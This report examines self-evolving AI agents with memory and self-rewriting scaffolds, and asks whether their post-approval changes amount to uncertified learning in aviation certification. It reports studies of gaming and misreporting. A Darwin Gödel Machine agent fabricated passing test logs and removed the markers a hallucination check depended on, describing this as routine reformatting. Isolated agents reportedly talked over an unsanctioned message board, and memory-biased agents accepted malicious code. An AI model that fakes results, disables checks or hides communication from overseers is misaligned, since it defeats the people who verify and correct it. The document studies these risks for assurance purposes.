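In the first tool experiment, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless task and then met a similar but riskier one. For example, a program that unpacks any archive might later be given one built to overwrite system files. On average across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of the 25 cases, either because the tool was faulty or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In the second experiment, agents had to package software from the Internet into which the researchers had hidden malicious code, and they almost never refused. Explicitly telling them to check for danger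 helped more than any remedy did elsewhere, but even the best model still accepted nearly a third of the projects.

On the workflow pathway, a program searched for the arrangement of steps that worked best on programming problems. It settled on a harmless-looking workflow that writes three answers independently and then picks the best one. When the request was for malicious code, the picking step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. Full compliance rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, and adding a safety reminder to the picking step only reduced it to 77.5%.

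### The same tests on newer models

An overlapping group at Shanghai AI Laboratory repeated the memory and tool tests on eleven newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5, report the following rates of unsafe responses without and with the biased records, for three of the models:

| Area | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
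|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40% → 100% | 50% → 90% | 0% → 0% |
| Customer service | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Medicine | 0% → 50% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Finance | 0% → 0% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 0% |

Each area has only ten cases, so a ten-point difference is a single case. The jump in customer service is still clear, and it appears in ten of the eleven models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the exception, with no failures in 40 cases, so a model need not follow a biased memory. Its predecessor failed more than half of what appear to be the same kind of cases, so susceptibility can change a lot from one version to the next. But the newer model's result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, and these cases test only one kind of bias.

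Warnings in the prompt worked unevenly. They reduced GPT-5.2's rate in sales from 100% to zero but left it at 100% in customer service. Two models became slightly worse in sales. In the tool tests, the agents reused unsafe tools in 24% to 56% of cases and accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious software. A warning cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate from 86% to 3% but didn't change how often it reused unsafe tools. For Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller open model, the warning didn't change the acceptance rate either. A developer therefore can't assume that a remedy that worked for one model, or in one area, will work in another.

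Liu and colleagues also studied agents that edited their own instruction files, called SOUL files, and here the change was for the better. They ran OpenClaw agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Stronger models tended to rewrite their SOUL files in response to what they read, while weaker ones mostly read posts without editing the file. Agents whose original file stressed security also changed it much less.

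The researchers then gave four models a file that one of the agents had rewritten, and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often against all four models. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, and from one to none for the strongest model. The agents had probably picked up caution from Moltbook, where 38 of the 100 most popular posts were about safety or attacks. Nobody had chosen this material for them, and they might have learned something else from a forum that discussed other topics.

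### Are the memories too contrived?

The researchers wrote the records for the refund tests themselves, and six short entries that all point towards a shortcut are not much like a year of real work. The agent's instructions also defined success as a high satisfaction score and listed how often each action had achieved one. One of the published prompts for simulated customers even instructs the customer to give high marks only if a sales agent lies about the product. These tests show how strongly a model follows a skewed memory, but not how often ordinary work would skew it.

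*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied biased feedback with larger memory stores, which were also built for the study and mixed correct entries with subtly misleading ones. Nine models answered three rounds of related questions, and each answer went into memory. About three quarters of the answers were unsafe in the first round. By the third round, the share was about 88% when simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution, and about 80% without such feedback.

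Comparing results with and without memory is more reliable than looking at the rise from round to round. On tool-use tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 78% to 89% over the three rounds even without memory, so the later tasks were probably harder. Memory made almost no difference to that model on those tasks. The difference was much larger on questions about subjects such as health and finance, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 21% of the third-round questions without memory, 55% with it, and 80% with memory and biased feedback.

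Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to the objection in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents write their own memories while doing harmless tasks, such as finding information on websites or moving objects in a simulated household, and then gave the same agents harmful tasks. All seven models became less safe, whether they used a fixed store of workflows or a ReasoningBank memory that kept growing. With the growing memory, the share of harmful web tasks carried out rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So even the model that had ignored every misleading refund record became less safe after storing memories of its own ordinary experience.

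Zhao and colleagues also ruled out prompt length as the cause. When they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38% and Claude's was 17%, almost the same as their starting rates. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, although every memory was harmless on its own. Their explanation is that records of completed tasks show an agent how to proceed but contain few examples of when to stop.

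Some of this change reflects greater ability rather than greater willingness to do harm. Zhao and colleagues found that in some cases that went from safe to unsafe, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. The agent had apparently failed to do harm earlier because it got the format wrong. Such cases made up 0% to 17% of the safe-to-unsafe changes on web tasks, depending on the model, and up to 39% on household tasks. The danger to a user is the same either way, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

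The fixed store raised GPT-4o's rate to 50%, almost as high as the growing memory did. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the loop is not the original source of the harm. However, a tester could have examined the fixed store before anyone used it, when the growing memory did not yet exist. In the household tests, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose early and did not return to its starting level for any model. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

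People build memory into agents because it also makes them better at their jobs. In Shao and colleagues' study, the programming agent that lost much of its caution also went from solving 23 of 50 software problems to solving 30. Reminding it to treat memories as references did not reduce that number, so improving safety does not always reduce performance. It did in Zhao and colleagues' study, where storing examples of refusals led agents to do less harm but also to begin refusing harmless tasks.

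The gains are a good reason to use memory, but they don't answer the safety concern because they come from tests of capability, not safety. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes this point in the heading "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence." A maintenance agent that now finds the right procedure faster may also have learned to approve worn tyres, and its speed score would go up either way.

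### Memory that nobody declared

All these systems have a component that their designers call memory. An airline that switches this component off can't assume that its maintenance agent starts each session afresh, because the agent also reads and writes the aircraft's logbook. Suppose that in April the agent adds a remark that the left tyre "wears fast but has been fine for an extra day". When another technician asks about the same tyre in May, the agent reads the logbook and the remark enters its context, just as a note from the memory component would have.

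The same is true of comments on work orders, draft emails, file names, saved search results and code that the agent has changed. This requires no special feature, only permission to write in one session and read in a later one. An ordinary remark written for a mechanic can influence the next answer as much as a deliberate note, even if the agent didn't intend it to.

Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents stored what they had learned on Moltbook in six places: the current context, new text files, log files, changes to Python code, the SOUL file and files describing skills. The researchers tested only the effect of changes to the SOUL file, because the other kinds of storage were hard to reproduce. Monitoring only that file would miss whatever an agent had stored elsewhere.

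An agent can also learn from records that another agent wrote. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board. If the maintenance agents at two airports can edit the same spreadsheet, each can pick up the other's habits, even if neither has a memory of its own. To find out what such an agent can remember, an assessor has to list every place it can write to and check which of those places it or another agent will later read.

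## Self-modifying scaffolds: agents that rewrite their own tools and code

OpenClaw agents stored some of what they had learned from Moltbook in Python code and skill files, which are part of the scaffold. An agent that edits these files changes the program around the model as well as the text the model reads. Some research systems go further and let an agent rewrite all of its own source code, while the model's weights stay frozen.

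### From a saved skill to new source code

The most limited change is saving a *skill*, a reusable set of instructions for one kind of task. The maintenance agent might save the steps it used to find a tyre limit in the manual. Its tools, standing instructions and code stay the same, and the skill affects an answer only when the scaffold selects it.

Systems differ in how they decide whether to keep a new skill. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) describes a library that adds a skill only after it passes training and validation tests. Hermes, an open-source agent framework, is much less strict. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, it scans skills from outside for security problems but by default doesn't scan those the agent wrote itself. The researchers tried 40 attacks using agent-written skills, and all 40 left something lasting in the agent. When they applied the scan to these attacks,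 it blocked only one.

*Creating a tool* goes further because a tool is a program. The model can depart from a skill it has read, but the computer runs a tool exactly as written. If the maintenance agent wrote a calculator for tyre tread, an error in it would affect every later use. The code that calls the tools stays fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a programming agent that changes its own tools while working on a task and decides for itself which ones to keep.

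An edit to the *standing instructions* affects every task. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a separate agent looks at usage statistics and promotes some skills to standing rules, which then appear in every prompt, while the model and the code stay the same.

A change to the *workflow* can alter the agent's answers even if each step stays the same. For example, the maintenance agent might drop the step in which a second copy of the model checks the answer against the manual. In the misevolution study, a workflow chosen for its benchmark score made the agent more likely to write malicious code.

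An agent that can rewrite its *source code* can make all of these changes, since the code contains the prompts, tools and workflow. Only things outside the files it can edit stay fixed, usually the model and the procedure that tests new versions. The Gödel Agent, one of the systems in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), replaces parts of its program while the program is running, so a checksum of the files on disk can fail to detect the change.

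### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can prove this for a realistic agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The search begins with one simple programming agent, with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a coding task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent implements the proposal in a copy of its own code, which produces a child. The fixed program then tests the child on a benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The search runs these steps 80 times.

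A child agent can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. The best agent on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. The program kept only the children that could still edit code, which was about half of them.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

q = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solved 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets q = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved only 30% but has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent.

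The researchers used the benchmarks SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages. The table shows the share of tasks solved with the original scaffold and with the best one from the search. It also shows the results when the researchers put other models into the same two scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Model | Original scaffold | Best scaffold |
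|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (tested during the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (tested during the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The weights are identical within each row. Most of the scaffold changes were ones a human engineer might have made. For example, the original editing tool could only overwrite whole files, and a later version could replace a single passage. Another change had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best one. The researchers had kept the first agent deliberately simple, so part of the gain came from catching up with ordinary good design. Still, the best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the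 SWE-bench team had reproduced.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over between models. This holds on SWE-bench, but on Polyglot the two other models gained little more than one point each. A change to the scaffold can help one model a lot and another very little, so a test result applies only to the combination of model and scaffold that was tested.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so the researchers tested only the most promising agents on 200 tasks and the rest on fewer. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the whole benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both.

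We should expect some drop like this when a search picks the highest of many scores. Suppose 40 agents can each solve 30% of tasks, and each is tested on its own random set of 50. The best score among them will be about 44% on average, just by luck. Luck probably mattered less in the actual search because all the agents faced the same tasks, but the search could also adapt to those tasks.

### Scoring well by defeating the check

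The model in these experiments sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call, followed by invented output. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, published by Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, describes a case in which the agent never ran its tests but wrote a log showing that they had all passed. The log stayed in the context, and the agent later mistook it for evidence that its changes had been tested. This couldn't raise the agent's SWE-bench score, because the benchmark runs its own tests.

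The researchers then used the same search to try to remove the fault. They had the scaffold write markers whenever a tool really ran. An agent lost points if these markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers from the log, so the check could not detect invented tool output and the model could go on producing it. A comment in the new code described the change as a switch to a "structured format", which sounds like routine tidying. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by detecting and deleting false tool calls.

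The researchers noticed the deception because they kept and read a record of every change. They also report that agents defeated the check more often when they could see its code. Hiding a check therefore helps, but here an agent still disabled the part of the scaffold that the check depended on.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems mostly improve how the search chooses parents or proposes changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a parent by how well its descendants perform, not only by its own score. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves the proposals by letting an agent compare its records on several tasks, or compare its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. Changing only the scaffold raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the same scaffold.

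Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, found smaller gains than the Mendel study when they tested agents on tasks kept out of the search. Over twelve runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Polyglot rose from 57.4% to 65.2% and GPT-4o's from 22.0% to 28.4%. The two studies used different models and starting scaffolds, so the separate test tasks cannot explain the whole difference. But testing on separate tasks makes these figures better evidence of how an agent would do on new work.

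In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into a proposed improvement, and no agent could edit it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this procedure part of the code that the agent can rewrite. The models, the choice of parents and the evaluation stayed fixed in the main experiments. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median result of five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as in the original system. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, it rose from 0% to 71%, against 63% for an agent that people had designed. (The starting score of 0% is misleading, because the first agent failed only to give its answer in the right format.)

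Some of what the agents learned also applied to a new subject. The researchers applied improvement procedures that the agents had developed on paper review and robotics to grading mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the best agents produced by these procedures scored 63%, while those produced by the original procedure scored 0%.

These agents also built a persistent memory that nobody had given them, and used it to record which versions had done well and what to try next. An assessor who lists the places where an agent can store information would therefore have to redo the list after each rewrite, because new code can create new places.

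The evaluation is the remaining fixed part, and researchers have begun to change that too. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) presents the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve together with the agents. Its developers call the work preliminary. A changing evaluation would make it harder to tell whether a later version is better than an earlier one or has only met a different standard. AIDE², another 2026 system that Darzi and colleagues mention, is more cautious and keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

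### Do tool libraries only grow?

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* argues that an agent adds tools when it needs them and keeps the useful ones even if they are dangerous, because selection rewards ability and almost never favours losing it. Tools can also combine into abilities that none of them has alone. For example, an agent with one program that reads files and another that sends emails can use them together to leak data.

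The paper's argument for the ratchet rests mainly on how the agents are designed. It illustrates the ratchet with a diagram of a growing library, but the surrounding discussion gives no counts of tools over time. It also argues that selection removes safety tools because they slow the agent down, so by its own account libraries lose tools as well as gain them.

In other systems, how much the skill library grows depends on whether anything removes old skills. *SkillZip* (2026) reports that the text of agents' skills grew to about five times its original length over five rounds when nothing consolidated it. In *SkillFlow* (2026), a system created about 63 skills over a run but ended with 11, after two sudden clear-outs. In *SkillForge* (2026), the system created 132 skills and retired 32, and its library grew to its limit of 100 and stayed there.

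Even a size limit may not stop a skill library from growing. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a library that could exceed its limit when every remaining skill had either proved useful or was too new to judge. Most removals happened because the library was full, and the system seldom retired skills or removed them as harmful.

Hermes now also has a maintenance program meant to stop skills from piling up, which Nous Research describes in *Curator*, part of the framework's documentation. By default, the program marks a skill as stale after 30 days without use and moves it to an archive folder after 90. It does this without using a model.

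The claim that libraries rarely shrink therefore fits systems that don't prune, but is false as a general rule. Even systems that prune would keep a tool that is both useful and dangerous, because they remove skills for being unused, redundant or bad for performance. The number of skills can also fall while their influence grows. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* deletes a skill after five rounds without use, but a skill it promotes to a standing rule leaves the library and enters every later prompt.

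Pruning still helps an assessor. Cutting a library from 63 skills to 11 reduces the number of possible pairs from 1,953 to 55. Pruning can also improve performance. In *Selm* (2026), an agent's accuracy stayed at 17.5% after the system added five skills, and rose to 30.0% only after it had added two more and marked down four.

### A benchmark in place of verification

When engineers change the software behind a landing-gear warning, they start with a reason, such as a revised requirement or a reported fault. They do an *impact analysis*, using the links between requirements, code and tests to find everything the change could affect. They repeat the affected tests and add new ones where necessary. Another person reviews the result, and the new version gets its own number in the configuration records.

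The Darwin Gödel Machine has equivalents for some of this. A failed task supplies the reason for a change, and the archive records every version and its parent, which is as good a record as many engineering teams keep. But nothing in the loop lists what else a change could affect. One agent, for example, removed the markers that the check relied on. An engineer who traced the markers would have found that this was their only purpose.

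Darzi and colleagues come closest to an automatic impact analysis. They fitted a formula that predicts an edit's benchmark score from the edit's text and the parent's score, before anyone runs the new version. The rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was only 0.18 to 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. This was enough to guide a search but far too weak to justify skipping a test. The formula also predicts only the score, but an engineer needs to know which behaviours will change.

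The benchmark is a poor substitute for re-verification because it combines all task results into one score. Suppose a parent solves 40 of 200 tasks and its child solves 100. The child may have gained 70 tasks and lost 10 that the parent could solve. In ordinary regression testing, engineers would have to explain each of those ten failures before release, but the search counts only the net improvement of 30 percentage points. A child that lost more tasks than it gained could also stay in the archive and become a parent.

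The test is not independent of the change either. In the SWE-bench experiments, the model that proposed improvements could read the benchmark's private tests for the failed task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the modifications and found no hard-coded answers, and the gains on other benchmarks support this finding. But the statistical bound for the runway detector required a function chosen without using the test set, and this search uses its test set in every round.

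Finally, a benchmark can rank versions without showing that any is good enough. The best agent on SWE-bench still failed half the tasks. An approved warning system has to meet all its requirements, even if it is the best of 80 attempts.

A manufacturer could still use such a search during development. Engineers can read a scaffold's code, whereas they can't tell the purpose of a network's weights by inspecting them. The changes behind the best SWE-bench agent fill about fourteen pages of the paper's appendix. A team could review them, discard what it couldn't justify, verify the result against written requirements and freeze it before approval.

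### Automated development

A product doesn't learn just because its company fixes faults between releases. One can argue that the Darwin Gödel Machine only automates that company's work, since each agent in the archive is a fixed program that another program may later replace. Mitchell's definition of learning as improvement with experience doesn't settle the matter, because it fits both the machine's search and a product taken together with its development team.

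The FAA's distinction is more helpful because it depends on where the process runs. If a supplier ran the search in a laboratory and delivered the best agent in fixed form, that agent would be learned AI. If the same search ran at the airline's maintenance desk and replaced the agent every night, the system would be adapting in operation.

If the argument is right, regulators can deal with the second arrangement without deciding what learning is. The code around a model is ordinary software, and a rewritten scaffold is a different program from the approved one. Existing rules on software changes forbid putting it into service without the required approval, whether a person or an agent wrote it. A checksum of the code would usually reveal the change. Self-modification may therefore be easier to classify than in-context learning, retrieval or memory, where only the approved program's inputs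 or records change.

This works best for workflows and source code. A skill is text in a file, so a developer could call it data, like a note in the agent's memory. A developer could even try this with tools, by getting approval for a general program that runs scripts and treating the scripts as data. The agent could then write itself a new tool every day without changing the approved code. DO-178C's provisions for parameter data would not fit these scripts, because an arbitrary script has no defined elements to check.

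A script that the agent writes for one calculation and then deletes is harder to classify. It is new, untested code, but it disappears with the rest of the context when the session ends.

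## The argument that this is uncertified learning, premise by premise

An agent can write a script for one calculation, retrieve a manual page that someone replaced yesterday, or reread a note from last month. None of these changes its weights, and each is hard to classify on its own. But one argument covers them all. It is a reconstruction from the reasons regulators give for freezing a model, not a position that EASA or the FAA has taken:

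1. Approval rests on evidence about how a fixed system behaves in declared conditions.
2. Changes to an agent's context, documents, memory or scaffold can alter its behaviour as much as retraining would.
3. No verified process governs those changes.
4. They therefore fall under the reason for excluding online learning, even where they escape the wording of the exclusion.

In *Mind The Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and list a "learning-and-memory myth" among the recurring mistakes in official definitions of agents. The label suggests they would not count new text in a model's context as learning. Someone who holds that view could add that the system is still the one regulators approved, so it does not need to be certified again.

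Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, take the opposite view. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and they read this phrase as covering in-context learning, accumulated memory and adjustment to feedback. The Act allows adaptiveness, so an agent is not unlawful just because it counts as adaptive. Engineers often use "learning" in the same broad sense. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes its frozen model with a growing memory as "deployment-time learning". The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also counts changes to prompt templates, tool descriptions, memory policies and document collections as learning.

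### One fixed function and a larger domain

The premise about fixed systems closely matches current practice. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The fixed part includes more than the weights. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, a manufacturer that changes the hardware or software platform running the model must analyse the impact, and the earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over.

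One objection is that a frozen language model is also a fixed system. It computes one function of its input, and a note from last month is a few more words of input, just as fog gives the runway detector a different kind of picture. If the applicant tested too few kinds of notes, the remedy is to declare a larger ODD and test more widely. The regulators' vocabulary supports this. Agogino and colleagues define an ODD as a description of a component's input space, and a language model's input space consists of contexts, including any notes in them. When conditions in service move outside the range the designer considered, the FAA deals with this through the same continued-safety programme it uses for conventional equipment.

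One reply is that the space is too big. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a window of 100,000 tokens, and counting each word as one token, the number of possible full contexts is

50,000^100,000 ≈ 10^469,897.

This is a weak reply on its own. A colour picture with a million pixels, each with three values from 0 to 255, has far more possible versions, about 10^7,224,720, and EASA still considers runway detectors. According to mefby, EASA accepts in its newest draft that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system. It is more useful to ask how many tests would represent the inputs that actually occur.

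A modest number of runway pictures may be enough. A few parameters, such as distance, light and weather, describe most of what the camera will see, and similar pictures should give similar corners. EASA calls a model stable if its output moves by less than ε when its input moves by less than δ. Contexts have no comparable measure of distance. "Defer the repair" and "do not defer the repair" differ by two words but have opposite meanings, while two notes with hardly a word in common can mean the same thing. Retrieval vectors don't solve this, because they mostly measure whether texts are about the same subject.

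EASA's glossary also defines a *novelty* as an input that fits the declared ODD but would have been outside it if the developer had known to add another parameter. Suppose an applicant declares that the agent's memory will hold up to 500 notes, in English, about tyres. The remark that a worn tyre "has been fine for an extra day" fits this ODD. The missing parameter is whether a note presents a lucky exception as normal practice. EASA lets the developer analyse a novelty and extend the ODD, but only after the agent has read the note.

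The other difficulty is that the agent's notes depend on its earlier answers, whereas fog does not become more common because the detector missed a runway yesterday. EASA's definition of an ODD includes the distribution of each parameter as well as its range, and here the distribution depends on the agent under test. Osmond and Jego argue that an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable by its developer. Their argument makes a larger ODD harder to defend, because an applicant cannot declare conditions it cannot foresee.

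### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

Suppose the applicant puts 3,000 independent questions to the agent and it makes no dangerous mistake. If its true failure rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3,000. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%.

The tests support a failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. With any higher rate, the agent would have failed at least once with a probability of more than 95%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit for *n* tests without a failure is close to 3/*n*.

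The result applies to one set of weights, one scaffold, one memory and one distribution of questions. Suppose the memory held 200 notes during the tests. On its first day in service, the agent handles 40 jobs and writes a note after each, so by the next morning it has 240 notes, and nobody has tested it with those. Repeating all 3,000 test questions after every note would take 120,000 questions a day. Most notes will probably change very little, but the original tests can't show which ones.

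*Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) describes a similar limit of its method, which compares an updated agent with the current one on a stored set of test situations. Developers have to refresh that set when the prompts, tools or frozen model change, because the earlier statement about coverage may no longer apply. Randomly chosen situations may also miss rare hazards.

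A defender of the larger ODD could treat the memory as another random condition. The applicant would then test 3,000 pairs, each with a question and a memory drawn from the range expected in service. This is statistically sound, but it requires 3,000 separately accumulated memories, because testing one memory with 3,000 questions would sample only one history. The resulting failure rate is also an average across memories. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every airline's agent gets one question in a thousand wrong, or that one airline in a thousand has an agent whose memory makes it get every question wrong.

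### Shallow changes and resets

Agents with memory provide good support for the claim that context can alter behaviour as much as retraining. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent stored lessons from verdicts on its work and from later corrections. With Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a version that only retrieved from a fixed set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had not solved before, with no change to the weights.

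*Memento-Skills* explains how this is possible by separating the model from the *policy*, the rule by which the whole agent chooses its actions. The probability of an action is

P(action) = Σ P(note retrieved) × P(action | note).

The frozen model determines only the last factor. Suppose it approves an extra day on a worn tyre 10% of the time after reading a cautious note and 90% of the time after reading a lenient one. If the agent retrieves a lenient note for 20% of such questions and a cautious one for the rest, it approves 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of them. Once lenient notes have piled up and it retrieves one 70% of the time, it approves 66%, even though the model responds to each kind of note as it did before.

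Critics of the argument can answer that most uses of context are much shallower than this. An agent that copies a torque value from a manual page has not changed how it handles any other question, and a lot of useful work is of this kind. However, we cannot tell from the mechanism alone whether a change is shallow. The agent might use the remark about the extra day only for the tyre it concerns, or treat it as a precedent for other tyres.

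They can also point out that a reset undoes the change. But an engineer can undo retraining too, by reloading the old weights file, and nobody regards online learning as harmless for that reason. A reset helps only if it happens before the change does any damage. The scaffold resets session context automatically, but memory is meant to outlast the session, so an airline that erased it every night would lose the benefit of having it. A reset also doesn't remove logbook entries the agent has made or bring back an aircraft that has already left on a worn tyre. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that such failures can accumulate while the weights stay fixed, after the model has passed its safety evaluation.

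"As much as retraining" is still stronger than the argument needs. Retraining can give a model abilities that no realistic context would, and context has little effect on some models or tasks. The argument only requires that changes from context can be large enough to make the test results out of date, and the evidence on memory clearly supports that.

### Was the learner itself verified?

One can dispute the claim that no verified process governs the changes, because the process came from training. The slot-machine network of Duan and colleagues learned within each problem because training had favoured weights that do so. A language model's ability to learn in context also comes from training. So if the applicant verified the trained model, it verified the process that governs the changes too.

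But training only selects an ability. Verifying that ability is a separate step that covers only what the tests make the system do. Testing an agent on a thousand unrelated questions, with its memory empty each time, shows how well it answers them but almost nothing about how it will behave after a month of accumulating its own notes.

For the objection to succeed, the applicant would have to test whole histories. It would first declare how many jobs a history may contain, what feedback the agent receives and who else can write to its memory. It would then start many copies of the agent with empty memories and run each through its own history. Some histories should include wrong feedback, shortcuts that happened to work, and manuals that changed halfway through. At intervals, testers would copy the agent, question the copy and discard it, so that the questions left no notes in the agent's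 memory. They would also need to ask about unrelated subjects, since in several experiments records of harmless work made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. Finally, they would delete a bad note and check whether the agent's behaviour recovered.

The rule of three applies here too, with a history as the unit. If 3,000 histories of 100 jobs each produced no dangerous behaviour, this would support a failure rate below 0.1% of histories. The test would require 300,000 simulated jobs and would not cover the 101st job in any history. That limit matters in practice because the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues followed was stable for 50 rounds and had collapsed by round 60.

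An applicant that passed such tests would have shown that a learning system is safe within certain limits, so it could fairly reject the label "uncertified" but not the label "learning". The FAA already has a category for such systems, learning AI, but it gives their assurance lower priority than the assurance of learned AI and expects that work to stay at an early research stage for more than three years.

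A developer can also govern the changes without testing a learner. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes agents for credit decisions in which only the scaffold can change. The agent chooses edits from a fixed library, and a fixed rule determines which ones are admitted, so the developer can list every reachable scaffold before deployment. Ten components that can each be on or off, for example, would give 1,024 versions, few enough to test them all. This is a counterexample, so the premise is true of many current agents but not of every possible one.

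Free text is harder to limit in this way. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* identifies admission to memory as the first point where temporary context becomes a reusable influence. It also distinguishes storing a statement along with its source from accepting it as a standing instruction. A program that reliably made this distinction would be valuable, but someone would have to verify it too. Few regulators offer an example to follow. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* notes that US guidance on model risk in banking, revised in April 2026, leaves out generative and agentic AI, and that no American supervisor has a template for controlling changes in agentic systems.

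### The reason and the wording

The FAA's position supports the last step of the argument better than EASA's does. The FAA's reason is that nobody can qualify each version of a system that keeps changing, which applies equally whether the change is in the weights or in a text file. EASA gives no reason for limiting the scope of Issue 2. It does state, in its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". It is reasonable to extend this to an agent that goes on developing from its own notes, but EASA has not done so. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes the same mismatch in medicine, where approval "was designed for a frozen artifact" and the agent changes afterwards.

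The reason applies more strongly to some kinds of change than to others. An inspector can read and delete a note but can't do the same with a changed weight. This advantage is real but limited, because the note shows what the agent stored, not how the agent will use it.

Applicants are also entitled to rely on the wording of a rule. The argument shows only that approval of the weights is not evidence about the agent after its memory or scaffold has changed, not that these agents are forbidden. Nannini and colleagues go further on European law, concluding that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. They object to changes that nobody can trace, so an agent that records the source and effect of each new note would have a better case.

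### All software has state

If stored information that changes behaviour is enough for learning, then aviation has approved learning systems for decades. For example, a maintenance computer might count landings and call for a tyre inspection after 200. The computer updates the count automatically, keeps it after a restart and changes its behaviour because of it, but nobody thinks the computer has learned.

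If the program stores the count as a 32-bit number, the count has about 4.3 billion possible values. An engineer only needs to test 199, 200 and 201 and check what happens at the largest value, because the code uses the count in just one place, where it compares it with 200. All values below 200 therefore have the same effect, and so do all values from 200 upwards. An engineer can't tell from a language model's code which notes the model will treat alike.

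The objection does defeat a crude version of the argument that counts any lasting state as learning. It also suggests a better design for some agents. If the maintenance agent could store only measured tread depths, and conventional code compared them with the limit, its memory would be about as easy to test as the landing counter.

### Pilots learn on the job too

Licensed pilots learn something on most flights, and no authority re-examines them after each one. If regulators accept pilots who change after they qualify, requiring software to stay fixed may seem inconsistent.

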